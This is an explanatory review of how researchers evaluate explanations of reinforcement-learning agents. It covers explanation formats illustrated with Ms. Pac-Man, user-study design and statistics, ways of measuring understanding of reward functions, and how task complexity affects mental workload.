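# How task complexity and explanation format affect human understanding of reinforcement-learning agents

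## Reinforcement-learning agents and the ways of explaining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to train agents that play games, control robots and drive simulated cars. Nobody writes the rules for such an agent, and it keeps no list of reasons that a person could read. Methods from the field of explainable reinforcement learning therefore produce pictures, sentences, diagrams or video clips meant to show people why an agent acts as it does. Only experiments with human participants can show whether people learn from these explanations, and the answer may depend on how hard the agent's task is and on the form of the explanation.

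### An agent at a junction

Many of these experiments use the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. A few larger "power pills" turn the ghosts blue for a while, during which she can eat them too. Suppose a trained agent reaches a junction. The corridor on the left is long and full of pills, but a ghost is coming along it. The agent turns right, where there are fewer pills and no ghost.

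The state is the information the agent has at a given moment. In *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), the agents received the current screen and the three before it, shrunk and in greyscale, because a single image does not show which way a ghost is moving. The actions are the moves open to the agent, which in that paper were up, down, left, right and do nothing. The reward function sets the score that the agent learns to maximise over time. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses rewards of 1 for a pill, 5 for a power pill, 20, 40, 80 and 160 for blue ghosts eaten in succession, and −10 for dying. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that gives the agent's action in each state, such as "right" for a particular set of four frames.

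The Q-value is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

In this formula, *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the policy and *R* the reward at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones, and 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that may happen next. For example, if the Q-value of going left is 5 and that of going right is 7, the agent goes right.

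In a sense, the agent's only reason for choosing an action is that the action has the highest Q-value, which is of little use to a person. The game has far too many possible screens for a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates them. The network used by Septon and colleagues takes in pixels, passes them through five layers and outputs Q-value estimates for the available actions. None of its weights is labelled with a concept such as "ghost". Training adjusts the weights until the estimates of future reward are good, and it never requires the network to produce a reason.

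Reading the reward function is not enough to tell what an agent prefers. When Septon and colleagues left the rewards at their standard values, the agent concentrated on ordinary pills, which are worth the least each, because the maze holds so many of them. Although they had designed the agents themselves, they had to follow the Q-values and moves over several full games to find out what the agents preferred.

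### One decision in seven formats

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of the input that most influenced the agent's action. At the junction, it would probably highlight the ghost. One way to make such a map is to blur the screen one patch at a time and measure how much each blur changes the agent's choice. The map doesn't show why those parts mattered, so the viewer has to infer the reason. For example, the ghost could be highlighted whether the agent hunts ghosts or avoids them.

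Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into the parts that come from different kinds of reward, which designers usually draw as bars. The bars for a left turn might show +12 for pills and −7 for dying, and those for a right turn +8 and −1. The sums are still 5 and 7, but the bars also show that by turning right, the agent gives up four points from pills to reduce the expected penalty for dying by six. The designer has to build this split into the agent before training. Septon and colleagues' network learns a separate Q-function for each kind of reward and adds them up to choose a move.

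The same turn can also be explained in a sentence, such as "Turning right, because a ghost is coming from the left." Some programs produce these sentences by filling in a template, while others compose them freely. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that sentences modelled on human explanations can sound plausible even when they have no basis in the agent's own decision-making.

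A decision tree is a chart of questions whose answers lead to an action. For example, if there is a ghost within eight squares on the left, the agent turns right; if not, it takes the corridor with more pills. Sometimes the tree is the agent's policy. In other cases, researchers fit a tree to imitate a trained network, so people see only an approximation of the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists ten works that use a tree as the policy and seventeen that use one as an imitation.

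A contrastive explanation compares the agent's behaviour with a known or expected alternative. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent to lose a life as fast as possible by deducting half a point for every time step it stayed alive. At a junction with a ghost on the left, that agent should turn left. Compared with that, another agent's right turn begins to suggest a preference for staying alive.

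A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. Here, it would show the same screen without the ghost and state that the agent would now go left. Huber and colleagues give a similar case, in which Pac-Man does not take the shortest route to a pill. An observer cannot tell whether the ghost is the cause or the agent has failed to recognise the route. An altered screen, in which the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest route, shows that the ghost was the cause.

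Last, a video clip can continue for a few seconds from the junction. A policy summary is a small set of states or clips chosen to show how the agent behaves. A program can select them by finding moments when the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward.

These formats differ in scope. The saliency map, the bars and the altered screen are local explanations, which cover one decision in one state. A policy summary is a global explanation, which covers the agent's behaviour across many states. The tree can serve as either, since the whole tree describes the policy and a single path explains one decision. Even a detailed local explanation may leave a person with no idea what the agent will do next. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of moves, which is roughly what someone watching a game would ask about.

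### Content and medium

Each format has two parts. The content is what the explanation tells, and the medium is the picture, text, speech, diagram or video that carries it. Most studies change both at once. The four formats that Towers and colleagues compared are typical:

| Format | Content | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | what the agent did after a similar moment in its training | video |
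| TRD Summarisation | the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps | text with a figure |
| SARFA | the parts of the screen that most influence the next action | saliency map |
| Optimal Action Description | the next action | sentence |

If people do best with the clip, the reason may be that video is easy to follow. It may equally be that the clip shows several seconds of the future, while the sentence describes only one move. The study did not include a written account of the same seconds, which would have helped to separate these two possible reasons.

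The experiments of Septon and colleagues have the same difficulty. Reward bars change from state to state, so participants who got bars saw them under still images, while those without bars watched short videos. The groups with bars therefore had extra information about rewards but did not see any motion.

A few experiments vary the format of an explanation while keeping its content the same. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) presents one decision-tree policy for a simulated highway car as a tree, as plain text, as text with simpler wording and indentation, or as a short computer program. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), an agent announces its next subtask to a human partner in the cooking game Overcooked-AI,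 with identical wording either shown on the screen or read aloud. Fernandes and Sardinha found no earlier systematic comparison of this kind in an established benchmark game. However, several people in the text group did not notice the messages until late in the experiment, so the two groups did not take in the same amount of content even though they were sent the same messages.

### How a user study works

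In a user study, researchers give participants explanations and then measure how well they predict what the agent will do, how they score in a joint task, or what they think of the agent. The results need a baseline, usually a control group that does the same task without explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha randomly assigned 38 participants, 14 to a control group, 14 to text explanations and 10 to spoken ones.

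That is a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition. Towers and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees every condition, and showed all four of their formats to 100 participants in random order. Such a design needs fewer people and controls for differences in ability between them, but what participants learn from the first format can affect how they respond to the second. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a study of explanations for product recommendations, uses separate groups for this reason.

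In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, each of the 231 participants saw one format, but predicted the car's moves both before and after seeing it. Because the tasks were the same both times, part of any improvement may come from practice. Practice should help every format group about equally, so the formats can still be compared. But no group repeated the tasks without an explanation, so the study cannot show how much an explanation adds to practice alone.

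Chance also produces differences. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. They need a stricter threshold when they run many tests. The Bonferroni correction, a common method, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests p must be below about 0.008.

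Researchers report the size of a difference, which significance does not measure, as an effect size. A common one is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Values around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. In the cooking game, the control group averaged 125 points and the two explanation groups together averaged 114. This difference is medium-sized (d of about 0.5) but not significant (p = 0.136). With 38 people, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if d was 0.86 or more, so its result is weak evidence either way. Small samples are common in this field, and a finding of no significant difference often means little more than that the study had too few participants to tell.

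Many studies also measure the mental workload of using explanations, meaning the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. The usual instrument is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings measure how hard the task felt to people, which may not match how well they did. Fernandes and Sardinha gave participants this questionnaire after each of four 80-second rounds, with ratings from 1 to 7.

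### How rare the studies are

Most methods for explaining agents have never been tested in user studies. A later, longer version of the survey by Milani and colleagues, cited by Towers and colleagues, found user studies in 16 of 74 papers (22 per cent). Saulières's newer survey, which covers papers up to 2024, found them in 55 of 238 (23 per cent). The two surveys chose their papers differently, but there is no sign in them that user studies are becoming more common. Saulières also counts 55 works that compare their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning. Without such comparisons, nobody can say which format is better.

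Human studies seem even rarer in explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers by keyword and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7 per cent. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, puts the share at 11 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from what each counted. A keyword search includes many papers that only mention explainability, and the 11 per cent figure excludes human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

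Existing studies often ask people only for their opinion of an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise this practice in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. In *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, Moll and Dorsch (2025) reviewed the literature from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

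## What it means to understand an agent and how studies measure it

Researchers have to decide what counts as understanding an agent if they want to measure more than people's opinions of an explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no consensus on how to measure explainability in reinforcement learning, and studies still give participants very different tasks.

### Seven kinds of understanding

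Researchers have used the word "understanding" for at least seven things that a person can do. The table applies them to a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Someone can succeed at any one of these tasks and still lack knowledge that another would test.

| What the person does | Example | What the person may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| predicts the next action | says that the agent will turn right at the junction | whether its training rewarded eating pills or staying alive |
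| names the agent's goal | picks "survive" from a list of four goals | which of two safe corridors it will take |
| ranks what the agent values | puts blue ghosts above pills | that a corridor full of pills can outweigh one ghost |
| acts as the agent would | steers along a route that earns a high reward | why the route is good, if several reward functions favour it |
| describes the strategy | writes "it eats pills and avoids ghosts" | what it does when the pills are next to a ghost |
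| chooses the better of two agents | picks the one that dies less often | why it dies less often |
| says that they understand | ticks 5 out of 5 | everything above |

The first six tasks can measure objective understanding, which is how well a person answers questions about the agent that have a known right answer. The last measures self-reported understanding. Some papers use "objective" differently. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanation methods, uses it only for measures that involve no people, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects the agent. A high score on these measures does not show that anyone has understood the explanation.

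According to Towers and colleagues, earlier researchers mostly asked people to predict an agent's next action. But agents with different goals often make the same move. If a ghost is coming from the left, for example, an agent trained to survive and one trained to eat pills would probably both turn right. Towers and colleagues therefore asked their participants to identify the agent's goal.

Asking participants to describe an agent in their own words gives them no hints, but researchers then have to score the descriptions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a study of 124 non-experts, combined such descriptions with predictions of an agent's moves in a simple strategy game. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose scoring a description by listing the factors it mentions and their order of importance,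 then comparing the list with the agent's reward function. They also suggest an easier task, in which people pick the relevant factors from a list that includes irrelevant ones.

There is some evidence that people can have one of these abilities without another. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) cite older experiments in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. In another experiment they cite, the people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do. They therefore recommend using more than one task to measure understanding.

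### Two scores for knowledge of the reward function

An agent's reward function is a convenient source of right answers, because the researchers usually wrote it themselves. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use two scores to compare it with what a person believes. They treat the reward as a weighted sum:

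$$R(s)=\omega^{\top}\Phi(s)$$

Here, Φ(*s*) is a list of features of the state, such as whether the agent has just eaten a pill, and ω is the list of weights that set how much each feature counts.

The first score is called feature ranking. Participants put the features in order of importance, and the researchers break both this order and the true one into pairs. The score is the number of pairs that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

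$$FR=\frac{|W_H\cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H\cup W_{GT}|}$$

*W*<sub>H</sub> is the human's set of pairs and *W*<sub>GT</sub> is the true set ("ground truth"). Suppose the true order is A, B, C, which gives the pairs A over B, A over C and B over C. A participant who believes the order is A, C, B has the pairs A over B, A over C and C over B. The two sets share two pairs and together contain four distinct pairs, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

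That participant got two of three comparisons right, but the score of 0.5 is close to what guessing achieves. The six orders of three features score 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so a person who picks one at random averages 0.4. The score also ignores the size of the weights. Weights of 10, 9 and 1 give the same order as weights of 10, 2 and 1, but two Bs are worth more than one A only in the first case.

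The second score, best demonstration, measures what people can do with their beliefs. Participants carry out a task in the way they think would earn the most reward under the agent's reward function. In one of the experiments, they had to find a route across a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1. The formula compares the reward of the participant's route with those of the best and the worst possible routes:

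$$BD=1-\frac{R(\xi^{*})-R(\xi^{H})}{R(\xi^{*})-R(\xi^{-})}$$

The symbol ξ stands for a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The best trajectory is ξ\*, the human participant's is ξ<sup>H</sup> and the worst is ξ<sup>−</sup>. If these earn 10, 7 and −2 points, the participant has lost 3 of a possible 12 points, and the score is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75.

Sanneman and Shah's 2021 version of the formula divided by the best reward alone. It would give 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 here, and the worst route would score −0.2. The newer version always scores the worst route 0 and the best route 1, but researchers must be able to work out the worst route to use it. Even a careless route will usually beat the worst possible one, so a score of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing how people score when they get no explanation.

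Best demonstration can also underestimate or overestimate a person's understanding. As Sanneman and Shah observe, people who know every feature and weight may still fail to turn them into a good plan, so a low score may reflect poor planning. A person can also score high by luck, if a route chosen for the wrong reason passes through valuable squares.

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested four measures of this kind with human participants. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together into a few underlying components. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, reports that the analysis found two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting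 behaviours are. Feature ranking belongs to feature alignment, and best demonstration belongs to policy alignment.

This is a good reason to report the two scores separately, since someone may do well on one and badly on the other. In a later experiment with coloured samples, for example, better explanations went with higher feature-ranking scores but not with better demonstrations. The validation is limited because it used only four measures, which is few for a factor analysis, and because the two components match a division that Sanneman and Shah had already proposed in 2021. A factor analysis also does not show that people with high scores would be better at supervising a real agent.

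Researchers can also use the comparison to find faults in the reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function implies, and treats the person's preferences as correct. A mismatch therefore means that the designer should change the reward function, whereas in a study of explanations it means that the person has misunderstood the agent.

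### The case for objective tests

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its "actionability", its ability to change what people do. They add that ratings may depend on who the participants are and how the questions are worded. If an explanation is meant to help a developer find a fault, researchers should therefore test it with a task that resembles finding faults.

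They illustrate their proposals with a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier who protects villagers from skeletons. Participants might predict whether the soldier will attack or move north, name its next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, or pick its overall goal from a list that includes dying as soon as possible. In a counterfactual test, they would say which change to the scene would make the soldier act differently. For instance, moving the villager three squares closer would give the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. If the explanations are meant to help with teamwork, researchers can instead measure the team's score or count how often the human and the agent get in each other's way.

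Gyevnar and Towers list drawbacks for every test. The next action may be easy to guess. An agent can also take thousands of actions toward one goal, so a developer would have to read many explanations to see the larger plan. Goal tests require training a separate agent for each goal. Sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label them by hand. Response times are easy to record but vary for many reasons. A team can score well without any explanation.

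No single test can fairly rank every explanation format, because some explanations state the test's answer. If researchers allow these explanations, the test is unfair to all the others, and if they exclude them, it is unfair to those explanations. For example, the sentence "the agent will turn right" makes the next-action test trivial. A counterfactual explanation does the same to the counterfactual test, and a description of the reward function does the same to the goal test.

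Gyevnar and Towers recommend a control group in every study. They would also keep some ratings, because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike and because ratings help check whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone with a firm but false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who has seen no explanation. Their paper argues from worked examples and reports no experiment, so evidence that ratings mislead has to come from other studies.

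### The case for satisfaction scales

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. In their account, a satisfying explanation helps people form a good mental model (an idea of how the system works), which leads to better performance and appropriate trust. If so, satisfaction is worth measuring as an early step in this process. A satisfaction scale can also cover matters that a prediction test leaves out, such as whether the explanation had enough detail and was useful for the person's own goals. It is quick to fill in and works for any explanation format.

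The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a short questionnaire. Its developers asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each item was relevant. All but one item passed, and many people found an item about irrelevant details confusing. The answers were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.86). Researchers still use the scale. For example, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used an eight-item version with answers from 1 to 5.

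The evidence that scores on the scale separate good explanations from bad ones is much weaker. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people, this large difference was not statistically significant (p < 0.08). The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors.

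Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, set a harder test. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming a US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group saw an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. A third group saw no explanation. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

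In the test, the average error was 2.52 years for the group given useful explanations, 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none. The errors of the first two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0025), but those groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. People who made smaller errors gave higher marks on two other ratings. Ratings therefore gave some indication of how well a person had done, but very little of which explanation was better.

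This study was not about reinforcement learning, but studies closer to the field have similar findings. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants' self-reported understanding and their accuracy in identifying goals. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which used text and tabular data, found no evidence that people predicted a program's output better when they had rated its explanation more highly.

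Ratings can also agree with test results. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the explanations that led to more correct predictions also received higher ratings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people working with agents, proposes a questionnaire whose results correlated with measures of teamwork. A well-designed scale may correlate with performance in some settings, but researchers can confirm this only by measuring performance too.

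*CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with cause-and-effect diagrams, relies mainly on ratings. Average ratings were above 4 ("somewhat agree") for most questions, and the paper also reports a small comparison of predictions. One expert said that the diagrams made them feel "more confident in predicting the agent's next moves", but this doesn't show that the expert's predictions were correct.

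### Reading an explanation and learning from it

Even an objective test can fail to measure understanding if the explanation stays on the screen. Participants who can see the reward bars for the junction can predict that the agent will turn right just by adding up the values. To test whether they have learned how the agent weighs pills against danger, researchers would have to remove the bars and show a new junction.

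*ReShap* (2026) is a recent example of a reading test. Its 50 participants saw a decision tree fitted to imitate a Ms. Pac-Man agent and the values of a few features, and had to work out which action the tree would give. The features came from a neural network and had no stated meaning. One question listed feature 2 as 6909.615, feature 4 as 2007.798 and feature 12 as 15111.683. Someone who had never seen the game could answer perfectly by comparing each number with a threshold and following the branches to an action.

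The answers counted as correct if they matched the tree, even where the tree differed from the agent. In a different game, about landing a spacecraft, one of *ReShap*'s trees chose the same action as the agent in 78 per cent of states. A person who read that tree correctly would still be wrong about the agent's action in the other 22 per cent.

"Next-action prediction" can refer to a test of reading or a test of learning. Gyevnar and Towers define it as predicting the action in a state from an explanation of that same state, which tests reading. In their illustration, however, participants study the Q-values in various scenes and then predict the soldier's move in another, which tests learning. The appropriate test depends on the use. An operator who always has the bars in view only needs to read them, but someone deciding whether an agent is safe in a new maze has to generalise.

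Researchers who work on language and classification programs have studied this problem in more detail. They call a program simulatable if people can predict its output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what happens when the input changes.

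In forward simulation, an explanation can give away the answer, which researchers call leakage. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a program could signal a positive answer with a full stop and a negative one with a comma, allowing perfect predictions without explaining anything. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimated that even explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one collection and 97 per cent in another. It corrects for leakage in the score rather than treating it as a fault in the explanation. The method separates explanations that reveal the answer from those that do not, measures the benefit in each group, and averages the two results equally. If the first group improved predictions by 30 percentage points and the second by 4, the score would be 17, however many explanations were in each group.

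*Evaluating Explanations* questions whether averaging solves the problem, since trivial explanations still raise the score, and instead withholds explanations during the test. Hase and Bansal did the same with human participants. In their forward test, students studied 16 examples of a program's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again, without being able to look back at them. The researchers also made sure the program was wrong as often as it was right, so that people could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

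Before seeing explanations, the students were right about 70 per cent of the time. The five types of explanation changed this by between −2.6 and +5.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. In the counterfactual test, people could still see the explanation of the original case while they predicted the altered one. One type, which pointed to a similar known case, improved accuracy by 9.5 points in this test (p = 0.032). Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may help only when people can see them next to the case in question. The evidence for this is weak, because only 32 students took part and the result would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five types.

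Tests of learning also test memory. Some of the students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. A poor result may mean that the explanation taught them nothing, or that they understood it but forgot it before the test.

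## Task complexity, the amount of information and mental workload

How much people remember from an explanation depends partly on how much there is to take in. An agent can become harder to understand for several reasons. A Ms. Pac-Man agent, for example, might earn rewards from eight sources instead of three, the maze might be ten times larger, or the person studying the agent might have to answer messages at the same time. An explanation that helps with one of these difficulties may not help with the others.

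### Five kinds of task complexity

In their 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah describe four factors that can make a task more complex: the number of features in the reward function, how easily people can interpret each feature, the size and kind of the environment, and the other work the person has to do at the same time. Sanneman's 2023 thesis adds the number of agents.

| Axis | Simpler case | More complex case |
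|---|---|---|
| number of reward features | pills and dying | pills, power pills, fruit, dying and each of four ghosts |
| interpretability of each feature | distance to the nearest ghost | an unlabelled number from a neural network |
| size and kind of environment | a grid of 25 squares | a robot arm moving freely over a table |
| other work at the same time | none | steering a second character |
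| number of agents | one robot | five robots sharing the work |

The thesis calls the number of features "reward complexity" and the number of agents "team complexity", and uses "task complexity" only for the number of tasks a person does at once. All five axes belong to task complexity in the broader sense of how much a person must take in to follow the agent's task.

A task can take many numbers to describe and still have a simple reward function. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. Each movement consists of 21 points with 109 numbers each, or 2,289 numbers in all. The reward function has only four features: keeping the cup upright, staying close to the table, and keeping away from a laptop and from a person. An appendix describes a smaller task on a grid, where a whole route takes 18 numbers and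 the reward function has two features. The arm's movements take more than a hundred times as many numbers to describe, but a person has only two more features to learn.

The size of an explanation is separate from the complexity of the task. "Turning right" is a short explanation of a move in a complicated game, while a chart with the value of every square is a long explanation of a small grid. Researchers can add features to the reward function to test how people cope with a harder task, or keep the task the same and add detail to the explanation to test how much detail people can use. Sanneman and various co-authors have run both kinds of experiment.

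### How the demands grow

When a reward function gains features, the demands on people can grow faster than the list of features does. Knowing the full order of importance of *n* features means knowing which feature in each pair matters more, and the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Increasing the number of features from three to eight raises the number of pairs from 3 to 28 and the number of possible orders from 6 to 40,320. The number of reward bars also grows, because each action needs one bar for each kind of reward. With the five actions of Ms. Pac-Man, three kinds of reward need 15 bars and eight need 40.

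People can avoid some of this work. Anyone who knows that A matters more than B and B more than C can infer that A matters more than C, and a list of weights shows the whole order. But predicting an agent's choices usually takes more than the order. To tell which of two routes the agent will prefer, a person has to estimate how much of each feature each route brings, multiply those amounts by the weights and add up the results for each route. That takes 6 multiplications with three features and 16 with eight.

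A video of the agent does not get longer as the reward function gains features. However, the viewer has to work out what the agent was trying to achieve, and this gets harder with more features because more reward functions would produce the same behavior.

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah predicted that feature-based explanations would work best in simple domains and behaviour-based explanations in complex ones. This is plausible. A short list of feature weights is exact and easy to remember, whereas someone watching a video can only guess at the weights. When the list is long, people may no longer be able to work out from it what the agent will do, but a video shows them this directly.

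### Experiments with larger reward functions

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah sorted a broad range of explanation techniques by the type of reward information each provides. They then tried the techniques with participants in scenarios whose reward functions had different numbers of features, and used several tests to measure how well the participants understood the reward.

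With more features, people understood the reward function less well and reported a higher workload. Explanations that stated the reward directly were effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions, which group detailed features into fewer, coarser ones, were the next most effective for understanding. In Ms. Pac-Man, an abstraction might replace the separate weights for pills, power pills and fruit with a single weight for food. In the scenarios with many features, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings, while full or nearly full reward information was associated with a higher workload.

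These results support only part of the prediction. People struggled with large reward functions, and a coarser explanation eased their workload. But showing behaviour did not become the best option as the number of features grew. Direct statements of the reward remained effective, and abstractions also give information about features. Complexity seems to have increased the mental workload of using detailed feature information more than it reduced that information's usefulness.

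However, the experiment doesn't rule out the prediction. It varied only the number of features, so it didn't test features that mean nothing to people or very large environments. Participants also answered questions about the reward function, and a direct statement of the reward nearly gives them the answers, as it does in a test of the agent's goal. Videos of the agent's behaviour might have helped more than a direct statement if participants had been asked to predict what the agent would do next in an unfamiliar place. Designers can also state a reward directly only if it consists of features that people have words for.

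### Second tasks and larger teams

The experiments in Sanneman's thesis also varied how many tasks people had to do when they received an explanation, and how many agents shared the work. The results suggest a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information about the reward function and keeping their workload low. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but their success depended on choosing groups that suited the domain, the context and the user. For example, a single weight for "food" would suit someone who wants to know whether the agent hunts or hides, but not a developer who suspects that the agent ignores power pills.

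More surprisingly, people rated scenarios with larger teams more positively than those with smaller teams. Sanneman suggests that people may prefer simple, separate plans for many agents to complicated plans for a few. For example, if a warehouse needs parts fetched, checked and delivered, three robots with one job each need only three short descriptions, whereas an observer of one robot doing all three jobs has to know which job it is on and when it will switch.

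If this interpretation is right, adding agents makes a task easier to follow only when it makes each agent's plan simpler. Adding robots would not help if they had to coordinate, for example to share one doorway, because the observer would also have to follow how they affect one another. The number of pairs of robots grows just as the number of pairs of features does. The finding also rests on people's ratings, which are a poor measure of how well they can predict what agents will do.

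### Naming a feature or watching the robot

Merker and colleagues compared feature information with behaviour on a real robot arm. The roles are partly reversed in this study, because the person teaches the robot. The robot watches people carry a cup and infers their reward function from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If people always hold the cup upright but pass a laptop at varying distances, the robot cannot determine whether the laptop is unimportant or people forgot about it. People can correct this with new demonstrations, but they first have to understand what the robot has failed to learn.

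Twelve participants guided the arm by hand. They knew all four objectives, and each worked under three conditions in varying order. In one, the robot's request named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the laptop. In another, the robot first carried out the movement it considered best, and participants had to spot the problem themselves. In the third, it only asked for a demonstration. An experimenter read the requests aloud. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tests how people use a correct explanation and gives little evidence about what happens when the robot misjudges its own uncertainty.

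Merker and colleagues scored the demonstrations by having the robot learn a reward function from them, then computing the true quality of the movements that function ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst movement to the best, naming the feature improved the robot's choices by 0.021. The choices got worse by 0.016 when people had watched the robot first and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. Naming the feature was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), though the difference was about 4 per cent of the range.

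Much of this advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. The robot could assume that people were attending to the laptop only when the request had named it, and it then gave less weight to everything else they did. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Without the weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the robot's choices worse, by 0.017. So the explanation helped mainly by establishing, for both the person and the robot, what the demonstration was about.

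People still seemed to understand the robot's problem better when it named the feature. They overwhelmingly reported emphasising that feature in their demonstrations, whereas those who had watched the robot often picked the wrong one. Their movements also changed. When the named feature was distance from the person, distance from the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as without guidance, which suggests they had stopped paying attention to it.

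A named feature can be ambiguous, though. An appendix to *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that some people took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, so they moved closer to it than before. Others tried to stay as far away as possible, so the two groups gave opposite corrections. The appendix suggests pairing the name with a picture of the intended movement, which would combine feature information with behaviour.

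The explanations did not significantly change people's workload. The average NASA-TLX scores were 25.6 with an explanation, 28.3 after watching the robot and 28.1 without guidance (p = 0.48). Participants moved the same arm through the same motion in every condition, so an explanation could reduce their mental effort but not their physical effort. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching found it easiest to make a small change to an existing movement.

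The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in workload. Its task is also a mixed test of the 2021 prediction, because a robot arm is a complex environment but the task had only four features. Under these conditions, a sentence about one feature directed people's attention better than a view of the behaviour did.

### When explanations add to the workload

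Earlier research on AI systems in general has produced mixed results on whether the added information in explanations increases mental workload. In their review of this research, Sanneman and colleagues report that explanations lowered workload in some studies because people could get critical information more easily, but raised it or had little effect in others.

An explanation takes effort to read but may save effort elsewhere. One sentence explaining why an autopilot is turning probably saves work for a pilot who would otherwise have to search three displays for the reason, but it only adds reading for someone who could have predicted the turn. In reinforcement learning, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues found in 2020 that people needed both a saliency map and reward bars to understand an agent significantly better than with no explanation, and that the combination imposed a disproportionately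 high mental load.

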